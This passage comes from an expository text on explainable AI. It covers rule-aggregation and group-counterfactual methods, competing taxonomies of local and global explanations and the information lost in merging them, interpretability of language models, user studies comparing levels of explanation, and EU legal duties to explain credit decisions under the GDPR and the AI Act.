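When two rules conflict, GLocalX keeps the one with higher fidelity and narrows the other. Suppose the higher-fidelity rule predicts refusal for anyone with debt above €10,000, and the other predicts acceptance for high earners with debt above €5,000. GLocalX narrows the second rule to high earners with debt between €5,000 and €10,000. GLocalX accepts a merge only if the merge does not worsen a score that balances fidelity against rule length. Finally, it discards the rules with the lowest fidelity.

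For a random forest trained on the COMPAS data, GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules to six, with a fidelity of 87%. Using all 1,515 rules together gave only 66%. Each rule describes the model near one defendant and can contradict the others outside that area, so a large collection of local explanations is not a global explanation. A decision tree that imitated the forest directly was more faithful than the six rules, at 91%, but Setzu and colleagues report its size as 452 rules. A tree at most four tests deep reached 89%.

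Three of the six rules are special cases of other rules with the same outcome, so they add no coverage. One rule predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will not reoffend, while another predicts that people with fewer than two prior offences and little time in prison will reoffend. Yet the defendants covered by the reoffending rules average 9.9 prior offences, against 2.8 for the others, so the printed outcomes may be reversed. A reader who has only the rules could not detect such an error from their fidelity.

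A more recent method, *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025), avoids the widening that makes joined rules risky. It uses feature attributions to identify the important features for each case, then finds sets of features that are often important together. It drops a set if a larger one occurs in exactly the same cases. Within each remaining set, it draws the smallest possible boxes around cases with the same prediction, then chooses a few boxes that cover as many cases as possible. If the refused applicants in a box have debts between €9,000 and €14,000, the rule doesn't apply to someone who owes €15,000, even if the model would refuse her too.

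Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 black-box models, 50 for each of 14 datasets, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. CFIRE found suitable rules for nearly all of them and ran up to 100 times faster than its strongest competitor. The choice of local explanation method strongly affected the quality of the rules, so an analyst should try several methods and compare the results on cases not used to build the rules.

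### Counterfactuals for groups

Counterfactuals can also apply to a group. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Guéret and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm for this and tests the explanations on users. This is difficult because one piece of advice rarely suits everyone, as with the earlier rule to cut debt by €4,000.

Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, give the members of a group a shared direction but individual amounts:

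x′ᵢ = xᵢ + kᵢ · d,

where d is the group's direction of change and kᵢ is how far applicant i has to go. With "less debt" as the direction, one applicant can have an amount of €500 and another €4,000. Applicants who need a higher income instead form a separate group with its own direction.

The method finds the groups, directions and amounts in one optimisation. It rewards small changes that reverse the decision, and penalises unrealistic records, splitting a case between groups, large numbers of groups, and groups with similar directions. The explanations are local if every case has its own direction and global if all cases share one. Between these extremes, a larger penalty on the number of groups produces fewer, broader groups. Furman and colleagues argue that a single optimisation is better than clustering first and finding counterfactuals afterwards, because the results of the two-step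 approach depend on the settings of the clustering algorithm.

In their comparison of global methods, their version reversed every prediction on the Digits dataset, while the competing methods GLANCE and GLOBE-CE reversed 30% and none, respectively. However, its average change was 17.1 units, against 11.2 for GLANCE. On the simpler Blobs data, all three methods reversed at least 99% of predictions, and theirs again required the largest changes. For an applicant, larger changes mean more debt to repay or more income to find. The method also works only for models with smooth outputs, because it follows their gradients, so the lender could not apply it directly to its 500 trees.

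### Clustering compared with splitting

Splitting produces descriptions automatically, since the sequence of splits that leads to a region describes it. Clusters have to be described after they are formed, and the description may fit badly, as with VINE's single tests, or require an expert, as with the pumps. CohEx can assign any new applicant to the nearest centre, but she would not learn which facts about her matter from being told that she resembles one group of applicants more than another. Meng and colleagues suggest restricting cohorts to those that rules can define, which would bring their method closer to splitting.

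The evidence on stability favours splitting, but less strongly than the table suggests. The repeated runs used the same data, and if its input is fixed, a tree search with no random steps will find the same regions every time. In the medical example, where LIME's sampling introduced randomness, agreement between runs was 47% for REPID and 41% for CohEx. Neither figure shows whether the groups would recur in a new sample of patients.

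The methods also differ in coverage. A tree places every possible applicant in exactly one region. With VINE, an applicant may fit several descriptions or none. In his tests, Britton averaged the curves when several descriptions fit and used the PDP when none did. When no rule applies, GLocalX predicts the most common outcome without giving a reason. For example, none of its six COMPAS rules covers a woman who has spent a long time in prison. Anyone publishing rules or cohorts should report how many cases fall outside them.

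Clustering can find groups that a greedy tree search misses. In the earlier example, the effect of income changed sign depending on whether two features agreed, so no single split helped. VINE would separate the rising curves from the falling ones because their slopes have opposite signs. It could not describe the clusters, since a test on any single feature would put half of each cluster on either side. But the analyst could then test every pair of features as a description, and 30 features have only 435 pairs.

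## Classifying methods and merging taxonomies

GLocalX combines explanations of single predictions into one set of rules for the whole model. Bodria and colleagues list it as both local and global. An applicant who searched their survey for local methods would find it, even though the final rules might not cover her case. Classifying methods by their output instead of the steps that produced it avoids this problem.

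### Placing a method

An analyst can place any output by asking:

- For which inputs does the author claim that it holds?
- What does the method return: an imitator, a property or an example?
- Which part of the model does it describe?

An explanation covers all the inputs that could contradict it, which may be far more than the one it was generated to explain. Bodria and colleagues illustrate this with ANCHOR, which explains a single prediction by finding a rule that keeps it the same even if the other features change. They applied it to a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. For one person, the rule predicted a lower income for anyone with at most a college education who was not married to a civilian. Its precision was 0.97 and its coverage 0.37. (The survey prints both with percent signs, but they are evidently proportions.) More than a third of the people in the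 data could therefore contradict the rule, so its scope is intermediate.

An imitator accepts an input and returns a prediction, so an analyst can measure its fidelity directly. A property is a number, curve or picture that describes the model's behaviour. Examples are real or generated cases, such as counterfactuals. Some methods return more than one of these. LIME fits a linear model (an imitator) and displays its coefficients (a property), so the catalogue should record both.

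| Output | Inputs covered | Returned | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME explanation of a refusal | One applicant and similar records | Imitator and property | Whole |
| Counterfactual for a refusal | One applicant | Example | Whole |
| SHAP values for a refusal | One applicant | Property | Whole |
| Chart of mean absolute SHAP values | All applicants, on average | Property | Whole |
| PDP | All applicants, on average | Property | Whole |
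| VINE curve for a cluster | The cluster, on average | Property | Whole |
| TREPAN tree | All applicants | Imitator | Whole |
| "Tree 212 tests debt first" | All applicants | Property | One tree |

SHAP needs two rows because its software produces outputs at two levels. Bodria and colleagues label it "L/G", which is correct for the software, but a regulator can't use that label to identify which kind of chart she has. The record should also include the words "on average", because an average, such as the lender's 12 points for a short credit history, may not match the value for any applicant.

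### One method under several labels

Surveys often give the same method different labels. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways of building a taxonomy:

- By functioning, meaning how a method extracts information from the model, for example by changing inputs slightly or by using the model's internal structure.
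- By result, such as feature importance, a surrogate or an example.
- By concept, with separate dimensions for matters such as scope and whether a method works on any type of model.
- By a mixture of these in a single tree.

Five of the papers used the conceptual approach and four the mixed one. The other two approaches had one paper each.

One of the methods that Speith traces through these papers is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how much a neural network's output depends on a concept chosen by the user. Suppose someone wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. She collects pictures with and without stripes, runs them through the network and records the activity in one layer. A linear classifier trained to separate the two sets of activity gives a direction in that layer that stands for "stripes". For each zebra picture,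 she then computes whether moving the layer's activity slightly in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The result is

TCAV score = (zebra pictures whose score would rise) / (zebra pictures tested).

If the model's score would rise for 80 out of 100 pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score doesn't show how large the increases are or how the other 20 pictures differ.

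Speith's tables contain these labels for LIME, counterfactuals and TCAV:

| Method | Labels in different surveys | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model; explanation by simplification; explaining with surrogates | The imitator it fits |
| LIME | Feature importance | The coefficients it displays |
| LIME | Mixed | The output format |
| Counterfactuals | Local explanation | The inputs covered |
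| Counterfactuals | Example-based explanation | What the method returns |
| TCAV | Concept model | The vocabulary |
| TCAV | Meta-explanation | The procedure, which combines several explanations |
| TCAV | Numerical | The output format |

Most of these labels are compatible because they describe different aspects of a method. But three of the labels for LIME mean the same thing, so merging the surveys by matching words would create two superfluous categories. Speith singles out "simplification" as misleading because a newcomer might think the method simplifies the black box itself.

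Surveys also give different answers to the same question, such as how a method works. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both attribute a neural network's output to its input features. One survey classes DeepLIFT as a perturbation method and Integrated Gradients as a gradient method. Another classes Integrated Gradients as a perturbation method and DeepLIFT as one that uses the network's structure. Both descriptions of Integrated Gradients are partly right, since it averages gradients along a path of altered inputs between a reference input and the actual input. A taxonomy that allows several values for "functioning" could record both.

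A more basic fault of the mixed taxonomies is that they present "explanation by simplification", "explanation by feature relevance", "visual explanation" and "local explanation" as alternatives, though one method can fit several. "Local" describes which inputs an explanation covers, while "visual" describes how it is presented. An ICE curve for one applicant is both local and visual, while a PDP is visual but not local. If a cataloguer can give each chart only one label and files both under "visual", readers can't tell from the catalogue which one covers a single applicant. Speith points out that LIME could plausibly go in all four categories.

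Some of these taxonomies also have no local or visual category for methods designed for one type of model. Speith calls this exclusion unfounded. Grad-CAM, for example, needs access to a neural network's internals and produces a heatmap for a single image.

### Two attempts at a merger

As a remedy, Speith proposes a combined taxonomy with a separate dimension for each question. It classifies methods by stage (interpretable by design or explained afterwards), applicability (any model or a particular type), scope, functioning, result and output format. Further dimensions cover the type of problem and the input data. Many dimensions allow more than one value, so LIME can be both a surrogate and a feature-relevance method.

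Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, worked on a larger scale. They reviewed more than 70 surveys, identified synonyms and arranged the resulting concepts in the order in which someone would build an explanation system: define the problem, choose the explainer, then evaluate it. They tried the scheme on more than 50 methods. The two mergers preserve different distinctions:

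| Question | Speith | Schwalbe and Finzel |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs? | Local or global | Local, including groups, or global |
| What does it return? | Surrogate, feature relevance or examples | A longer list, with separate entries for counterfactuals, rules and dependence plots |
| Which part of the model? | No dimension | Processing or internal representation |
| How good is it? | Fidelity, as a possible addition | Many measures, including fidelity and coverage |

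Neither Speith's taxonomy nor Schwalbe and Finzel's has a separate level between local and global. Speith mentions that Sokol and Flach proposed one, "cohort", but leaves it out of his combined taxonomy. Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy says a local explanation is valid in a neighbourhood of "one or a group" of inputs, but their list of basic terms says it explains individual decisions. A VINE curve for 3,000 applicants is therefore local under the first definition but fits neither level under the second. Their measure of coverage, the share of inputs for which an explanation is reliable, could supply some of the missing information if authors reported it.

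The third row of the table matters for TCAV. Both merged taxonomies classify it as global, but only Schwalbe and Finzel's also records that it describes an internal representation. The label "global" is questionable because a TCAV score for zebras summarises only pictures of zebras, so no picture of a bus could count as evidence against it. The score is intermediate if judged by the inputs it covers, and it combines sensitivities that are each calculated for a single picture.

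Speith resolves the conflicting labels by putting both TCAV and counterfactuals under feature relevance in his taxonomy. He adds that subcategories could separate the model's own features from concepts defined by the user. Feature relevance suits TCAV but fits counterfactuals less well. A counterfactual that changes an applicant's debt from €12,000 to €8,000 produces a record that the lender would accept. It doesn't rank debt against her other features, and an equally small change to another feature might also have worked. Schwalbe and Finzel preserve this distinction by listing counterfactuals separately.

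Their table of methods probably swaps the entries for PDP and ICE. It marks ICE as global and leaves the PDP unmarked, but their text describes the PDP as showing a feature's global influence and ICE as its local equivalent. Speith proposes a searchable database of classified methods, which would be useful, but anyone who filled it by copying published tables would copy such mistakes too. Each entry needs a quoted definition or a worked example that a later reader can check.

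### The steps of a merge

A merger is easier to check if its author carries it out in this order:

1. List every category with its full definition, and note which question it answers.
2. Build a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of another.
3. Mark each one-to-many cell, where a single old category corresponds to several new ones.
4. Test the crosswalk on awkward methods by classifying each under both sets of definitions.
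5. Record which distinctions the merged version drops.

Listing each taxonomy's definitions before merging prevents terms from being matched just because they share a name. Schwalbe and Finzel mention "scope" as another name for the object of explanation, such as a model's processing or its training, while Speith uses it for the distinction between local and global explanations. "Local" also has a second meaning in "local perturbations", where it describes how far a method moves the inputs.

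A more damaging mismatch would arise if a survey used "global" to mean "model-agnostic", or applicable to any type of model. LIME would then count as global even when it explained a single refusal, because it needs only inputs and outputs, while a method that used a random forest's internal structure to summarise the whole forest would not. The crosswalk should map this "global" category to the applicability dimension and leave the scope blank until someone has checked each method.

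Researchers can also disagree about applicability. Bodria and colleagues call TREPAN model-specific because its designers built it for neural networks. Guidotti and colleagues mark it as generalisable because it only queries the network, and Schwalbe and Finzel call it model-agnostic. The first label describes what the designers intended, while the other two describe what the method requires. TREPAN's scope is global whichever label is used.

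This crosswalk compares how several taxonomies would file explanations made after training:

| Taxonomy | Imitator of the whole model | Property of the whole model | Explanation of a group | Explanation of one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues (2018) | Model explanation | Inspection | No category | Outcome explanation or inspection |
| Sokol and Flach (2019) | Global | Global | Cohort | Local |
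| Bodria and colleagues (2021) | Global | Global | No category | Local |
| Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) | Global | Global | Local | Local |
| Nauta and colleagues (2022) | Model explanation | Inspection | No category | Outcome explanation |
| Molnar, third edition (2025) | Global | Global | Global method applied to a subset | Local |
| ISO/IEC draft (2025) | Global | Global | No category | Local |
| *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) | Global | Global | No category | Local |

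The taxonomies from 2025 and 2026 are no finer than the older ones. The taxonomies are least consistent in how they classify group explanations. Someone looking for these would have to search under "cohort", "local" and "global", and would still miss those in surveys without a suitable category. "Inspection" is a one-to-many category because it appears in two columns of the first row.

### How inspection disappeared

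The surveys by Guidotti and colleagues (2018) and Bodria and colleagues (2021) are a good test of these steps because the second extends the first and they share three authors. The 2021 survey's discussion of earlier work describes the 2018 survey's three problems for an existing black box: model explanation, outcome explanation and inspection. It links model explanation to global explainers and outcome explanation to local ones, but links inspection to neither. Its own classification divides methods for existing black boxes into global and local.

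In 2018, the PDP was one of the examples of inspection. In 2021, it appears in the software package DALEX, among tools for global explanation such as performance measures and importance scores. The survey's table lists DALEX under feature importance, as both local and global, but does not show that DALEX draws PDPs.

In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues classified ICE curves as inspection methods, alongside other methods based on partial dependence. Bodria and colleagues listed DALEX's "ceteris-paribus profiles", which are ICE curves under another name, among the package's local tools. This split the inspection category in two, which was an improvement for anyone interested in scope, because the 2018 category had no fixed scope.

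The merger also moved the PDP from inspection to global explanation, a category whose definition it doesn't meet. Bodria and colleagues define a global explanation as complete and valid for any instance. A PDP is neither, since it shows one feature at a time and only the average effect. Guidotti and colleagues' definition of inspection didn't require either property.

Checking individual methods reveals further problems, some of which were already present in 2018:

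| Method | 2018 category | Level under the 2021 definitions |
|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Model explanation | Global |
| Recommendations for reversing a random forest's decision about one case | Model explanation | Local |
| LIME | Outcome explanation | Local |
| PDP | Inspection | Global, though not complete |
| ICE curve | Inspection | Local |
| Integrated Gradients | Inspection | Local |
| TreeView, which shows a surrogate tree for a neural network | Inspection | Global |

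The recommendations in the second row resemble counterfactuals, since the method follows the paths through a forest's trees to find changes that would turn a negative decision into a positive one. Guidotti and colleagues treat the recommendations as a global predictor, although each set is about one case. TreeView has the opposite problem, since it builds a surrogate tree but appears under inspection. Replacing "model explanation" with "global" throughout the 2018 table would put the recommendations at the wrong level, so anyone merging the taxonomies has to reclassify at least the awkward methods themselves.

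### Measuring the loss

Information theory offers a rough measure of what a merger discards. The entropy of a set of categories is

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of methods in category i. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Four equally common categories carry 2 bits, because two such questions are enough to identify one of them.

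Take twelve methods that have appeared in earlier sections:

| Category | Methods | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | TREPAN, GLocalX | 2 |
| Inspection | PDP, ALE, permutation importance | 3 |
| Intermediate | VINE, REPID, CohEx | 3 |
| Per-prediction | LIME, SHAP, ICE, counterfactuals | 4 |

The shares are 1/6, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/3, which gives 1.96 bits. If a cataloguer keeps only "global" and "local", the result depends on where she puts the intermediate methods:

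| Treatment of intermediate methods | Global | Local | Information kept | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as global | 8 | 4 | 0.92 bits | 1.04 bits |
| Counted as local | 5 | 7 | 0.98 bits | 0.98 bits |

Either way, merging the categories loses about half of the information. Guessing the most likely original category from the merged label alone would be correct for 7 of the 12 methods.

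Counting intermediate methods as local keeps slightly more information because the two groups are closer in size. That doesn't make it the better choice, because entropy weights all confusions equally, while a catalogue's users usually care about some more than others. Counting them as local leaves both labels ambiguous. Counting them as global keeps "local" unambiguous, so an applicant who filters for it will see only methods that explain single predictions.

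The figures also depend on which methods a survey includes. Guidotti and colleagues' main table has 22 methods for model explanation, 7 for outcome explanation and 13 for inspection. These three categories carry 1.44 bits of information. If all the inspection methods were classified as global, the two remaining categories would have 35 and 7 methods and carry 0.65 bits, less than half as much. A survey that contained only LIME and its variants would lose no information, because all of its methods would be local before and after the merger.

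A second column can recover some of the loss. If the cataloguer counts intermediate methods as global but also records whether each method returns an imitator, she can separate the two surrogates from the other six global methods. This raises the information from 0.92 to 1.46 bits. The rest is lost because inspection and intermediate methods are still grouped together. Bodria and colleagues have a similar column for explanation type, with values including rules, feature importance, prototypes and counterfactuals. It distinguishes TREPAN from DALEX but has no type for dependence plots.

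With only the merged label, a reader can no longer answer several practical questions:

- Can an auditor run the explanation on new cases and measure its fidelity directly?
- Does it cover the model's behaviour as a whole, or only one property?
- Does it apply to a particular group, and which conditions define that group?
- Would an exception refute it, or is it a statement about averages?

The four categories were also not enough to fully answer the last question. A rule for a region and an average curve for a region are both intermediate, but a single exception refutes only the rule.

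Some cataloguers have good reasons to accept these losses. Two labels are easy to learn, and people who classify the same method are more likely to agree. Speith warns that a scheme with more than 30 dimensions, like Sokol and Flach's fact sheets, no longer gives an overview. Coarse labels also make it possible to pool surveys that recorded nothing finer. If one survey distinguishes surrogates from inspection and another uses only "global", a cataloguer can add their counts only under "global", unless someone reclassifies the second survey's methods. A cataloguer can keep most of the advantages of both coarse and fine labels by displaying two labels and recording the original category in a separate column.

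### Language models as test cases

Methods for explaining language models are hard to classify with these taxonomies because many of the methods describe a model's internal workings. One method draws a graph for a single prompt. The nodes are internal features active while the model processes the prompt, and the links show estimates of how strongly these features influence each other and the next word. Another method builds a dictionary of internal features from the model's activity on a large amount of text. Xie and Al-Moubayed used such a dictionary for GPT-2 Small.

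| Output | Inputs covered | Returned | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words in a prompt | One prompt | Property | Whole |
| Graph for a prompt | One prompt | Property | Internal features and their links |
| Dictionary of internal features | All prompts | Imitator of internal activity, with a property for each feature | One or more layers |
| The model's written account of its answer | One prompt | Property, stated in words | Whatever the account mentions |

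The graph shows why a taxonomy needs separate dimensions for scope and for the part of the model being explained. Calderon and Reichart label mechanistic interpretability "global", which suits the dictionary, but a reader who saw that label on the graph might assume that the same links operate for other prompts. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) has separate axes for scope and focus, so it can describe the graph as local in scope with a focus on internal components. Schwalbe and Finzel's scheme can do the same, even though it predates these graphs. Speith's scheme would class both the graph and the highlighted words as local feature-relevance methods, and only the "functioning" label might indicate that the graph concerns the model's internals.

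Some versions of the graph first replace parts of the network with a more readable imitation, then trace influences through it. Like LIME, they return a property read from an imitation, so the entry should list both the property and the imitation. An analyst also has to check that the imitation behaves like the original on the prompt being explained.

Each label in the feature dictionary needs its own check, even though the dictionary as a whole looks global. Suppose a researcher labels a feature "legal language" after reading the 20 passages that activate it most strongly. The label is a claim about every prompt, so any cookery text that activates the feature would count against it, but the researcher has read only passages chosen for their high activation. The catalogue should record the claim as global and note separately how many inputs the researcher examined, including how many activated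 the feature weakly.

A language model's written explanation of its own answer is local because it concerns one prediction, but this classification does not establish whether the explanation is true. For example, a model might write that it recommended refusing a loan because the applicant's debt was too high. The model generates this explanation as it would any other text, and it need not describe the calculation that led to the recommendation. An auditor could test it by lowering the debt in the prompt and checking whether the recommendation changes.

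The phrase "one prediction" is also ambiguous for language models. A model that writes a 300-word answer makes at least one prediction for each word, and each depends on the words before it. A graph for the first word doesn't explain the whole answer. Schwalbe and Finzel describe a similar adjustment for images and video, narrowing a question such as "Why this class?" to one part of the picture or one stretch of time. The entry for a language model should therefore specify the prompt and which predicted words the explanation covers.

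## Choosing the level for a question, a reader and a legal duty

A lender can label every explanation correctly and still send someone the wrong one. The right level depends on what the reader has to decide:

| Question | Reader | Level | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would reverse this refusal? | Refused applicant | One prediction | Counterfactual or ICE curve |
| Does the model treat the self-employed differently? | Regulator | Groups, side by side | Average effects and refusal rates for each group |
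| Why does the model make certain mistakes? | Developer | One prediction, then a group | SHAP values, then a search for regions |
| Is the model fit for use? | Approval committee | Whole model, then regions | Global curves with their heterogeneity |

### What goes wrong at the wrong level

Suppose the lender sends a refused applicant its model's average feature importances. In the simplified model, credit history and employment status each have a mean absolute SHAP value of 6 points. Her predicted risk is 32% and the limit is 25%. If she subtracts 6 points, she gets 26% and concludes that a longer credit history would not be enough. But it would lower her predicted risk to 12%, and the lender would accept her. Subtracting her own SHAP value of 8 points would give 24% and the right conclusion, but only by luck. She needs an ICE curve or a counterfactual to see how a longer credit history would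 change her prediction.

A regulator who has to approve the model would learn little from ten individual cases. If she draws ten refusals at random and finds no faults, up to 26% of all refusals could still be faulty at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. If the lender picks the ten, she can't calculate this limit.

Single refusals also leave out the comparison she needs to check how the model treats a group. In the simplified model, all ten refused applicants would be self-employed with short histories, and their explanations would be identical. She would not see the salaried applicants with equally short histories, whom the model accepts. Sampling from all applicants helps only with large groups. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample of ten would include nobody from it about 60% of the time.

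She can answer her question from the figures for both groups. A short history adds 20 points for the self-employed and 4 for the salaried, and the lender refuses half of the self-employed and none of the salaried. These figures show that the lender treats the groups differently, but not whether the difference is unfair. Even if the predictions are accurate for both groups, she would still have to decide whether the lender may use employment status at all.

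Averages are a poor tool for debugging because they hide faults that affect few records. Suppose one branch enters debts in cents instead of euros for 200 of the lender's 10,000 applicants, and this raises their SHAP values for debt from 5 points to 30. The mean absolute value over all applicants rises by only half a point. If a developer sorts the individual values, the 200 appear at the top. She can see from any one of these records that the debt is absurd, but she has to examine them as a group to discover that all 200 came from the same branch.

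An approval committee should begin with the whole model, then look at regions wherever heterogeneity is high. For some models, exact global explanations are easier to compute than exact local ones, so limited computing power is not always a reason to settle for explaining single cases.

### Experiments that compare levels

In an early experiment on this, *Explaining Models* (2019), Jonathan Dodge and colleagues asked more than 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Some saw explanations of the model in general, and others saw explanations of a single prediction. Explanations of single predictions were better at exposing unfair differences between particular cases. General explanations made people more confident that they understood the model and tended to make it seem fairer. A lender could exploit this by showing general explanations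 to people who should be looking for individual errors.

Few later studies allow such a comparison. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counts 69 studies that used local explanations, four that used only global ones, and nine that used both.

Studies that added global explanations to local ones had conflicting results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) cites two studies in which global explanations helped users understand the model. One of these also found that global explanations increased trust but made excessive trust less likely. In two other studies, global explanations added to the workload without improving performance.

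According to the survey, the results probably differed because the studies used different tasks. The favourable studies involved predictions from recorded data, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. Users can't verify such a prediction by looking at the record, so it helps them to know how each variable usually affects the outcome. In the unfavourable studies, users could read a text and check the explanation, for example by finding the keyword that determined the prediction. Loan applications resemble the first kind of task, which suggests that loan officers would benefit from seeing both levels. But four studies are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effects of different users and software.

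*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations under European data protection law should contain. Some considered a global SHAP chart completely unhelpful for understanding a decision, while most found SHAP values for the individual case helpful to some degree. Opinions of LORE, a method that explains a prediction with a rule, ranged from "not at all helpful" to "very helpful". Some experts recommended combining global and local explanations, and one preferred only local explanations in words. These opinions concern explaining a decision, so they do not show which level would help someone approve a model.

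A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to global, local or combined explanations of the same model. Researchers would then ask everyone what would reverse a particular refusal and whether the model treats two groups differently. Local explanations should help more with the first question, and global ones with the second if they show each group separately. A study that averaged the two scores might find no difference between the levels, even if each had a large effect on one question.

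### Letting one explanation prompt the next

Baniecki and colleagues argue against choosing a single explanation, because each answer raises further questions. They sort explanations by what they describe (the data, the whole model or a single case) and by the form of the answer. An answer can divide a result among features, draw a curve for one feature, or show how common its values are. Their analysis of the footballer model goes through these questions, with a different method for each:

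1. Which factors matter most for Ronaldo's estimated value? (SHAP values)
2. What would the model estimate if he were younger or older? (an ICE curve)
3. How many players are his age? (a histogram)
4. Is the effect of age typical? (the PDP)
5. Does the same pattern appear in the original data? (a plot of actual values by age)
6. Which features matter most across all players? (permutation importance)

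Baniecki and colleagues set out which kinds of explanation can follow which in a context-free grammar, a formal system in which each rule replaces a placeholder with specific items and further placeholders. After an ICE curve, for example, the analyst can look at the feature's distribution, move to the PDP, or stop. Software can use the grammar to work out in advance which charts to offer next.

The grammar has no category for groups, though an analyst will often need one. If the refused applicant's ICE curve is steeper than the PDP, the analyst will want to know for which other applicants the feature has a larger effect, and will need a regional method such as REPID to find out.

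Baniecki and colleagues tested part of this approach on 30 people, most of them students. Participants examined a random forest that predicts acute kidney injury in patients with COVID-19, and judged whether its prediction was right for each of 12 patients. Half of the predictions were wrong. For each patient, participants first saw a feature attribution, then an ICE curve for the most important feature, and finally SHAP values with another ICE curve. They could change their answer at each stage:

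| | After one explanation | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| Answers given with confidence | 23.1% | 29.4% | 35.3% |

Accuracy rose by a total of 13.6 percentage points (p = 0.002). The gain had a standard deviation of 11.4 points across patients, so the standardised effect was about 1.2. Most of the gain came from the first ICE curve.

Some of the gain in accuracy came from fewer "I don't know" answers, which counted as incorrect and fell from 12.8% to 5.2% of all answers. Accuracy also rose, from 60% to 69%, among participants who gave a definite or tentative answer.

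More explanations did not always help. For one patient, the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 53% after the second explanation, then fell to 33% after the others. Of the 21 people who commented on drawbacks, 15 mentioned the extra analysis and the risk of overload.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of level. Participants received explanations in stages, all about the same patient, and had global charts available throughout. Everyone saw the explanations in the same order, and Baniecki and colleagues describe no comparison group that had more time with the first explanation. Participants said that comparing local with global explanations influenced them most in 19% of their judgements, but this is only their own account of what helped.

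*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) varied the order of explanations while keeping their content the same. One group generated and analysed a PDP, permutation importance and SHAP values in sequence, while another analysed all three together. With only ten people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, so this one is better suited to finding usability problems than to deciding which order works best.

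### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone. People subject to such decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and a right to contest the result. The preamble also mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but it is not binding in the way the articles are.

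*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that scholars disagreed for six years over whether this wording creates a right to an explanation. In 2017, Goodman and Flaxman argued that it does, while Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it does not. Wachter and her colleagues distinguished how a system works in general from why it decided a particular case, and held that the binding articles require only general information. Their distinction roughly matches the one between global and local explanations, though information about a whole system can also include its purpose and the kinds of data it uses.

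The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

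The court held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible to her. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. An ICE curve or a counterfactual can show this, but a chart of average importances cannot.

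A company also can't refuse outright by claiming that the information is a trade secret or includes other people's data. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

Before the 2025 judgment, readings of the GDPR differed on the level of explanation required. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes the opinion of an Advocate General, a legal adviser to the CJEU, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The opinion called for both the overall weights of the factors and the reasons for the individual result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal required only the overall weights in 2023, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. This narrower reading has been hard to defend since the 2025 judgment, because overall weights don't explain an individual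 result. The judgment still lets companies choose a method and doesn't specify how much detail each part of the explanation needs.

Górski thinks neither reading goes far enough. He wants lenders to justify their decisions with the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and the reasoning that connects them. An attribution can show that debt added 11 points to an applicant's predicted risk, but not why the lender set its limit at 25% or why it may use her employment status. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits Edwards and Veale (2017) with a related objection, that even an accurate attribution is not meaningful if the person can't use it to contest or correct the decision. A useful legal explanation therefore needs more than the right level of granularity.

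### The AI Act and consumer credit law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products. These are the main duties to explain, with the GDPR for comparison:

| Provision | Who must inform whom | What they must explain | Application date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation using the data informs the person | The mechanism and its result | May 2018 |
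| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | The lender informs the consumer | The credit assessment, including its logic and effects | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider informs the deployer | How to interpret and use the system's output | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer informs the affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on its face, but disputable |

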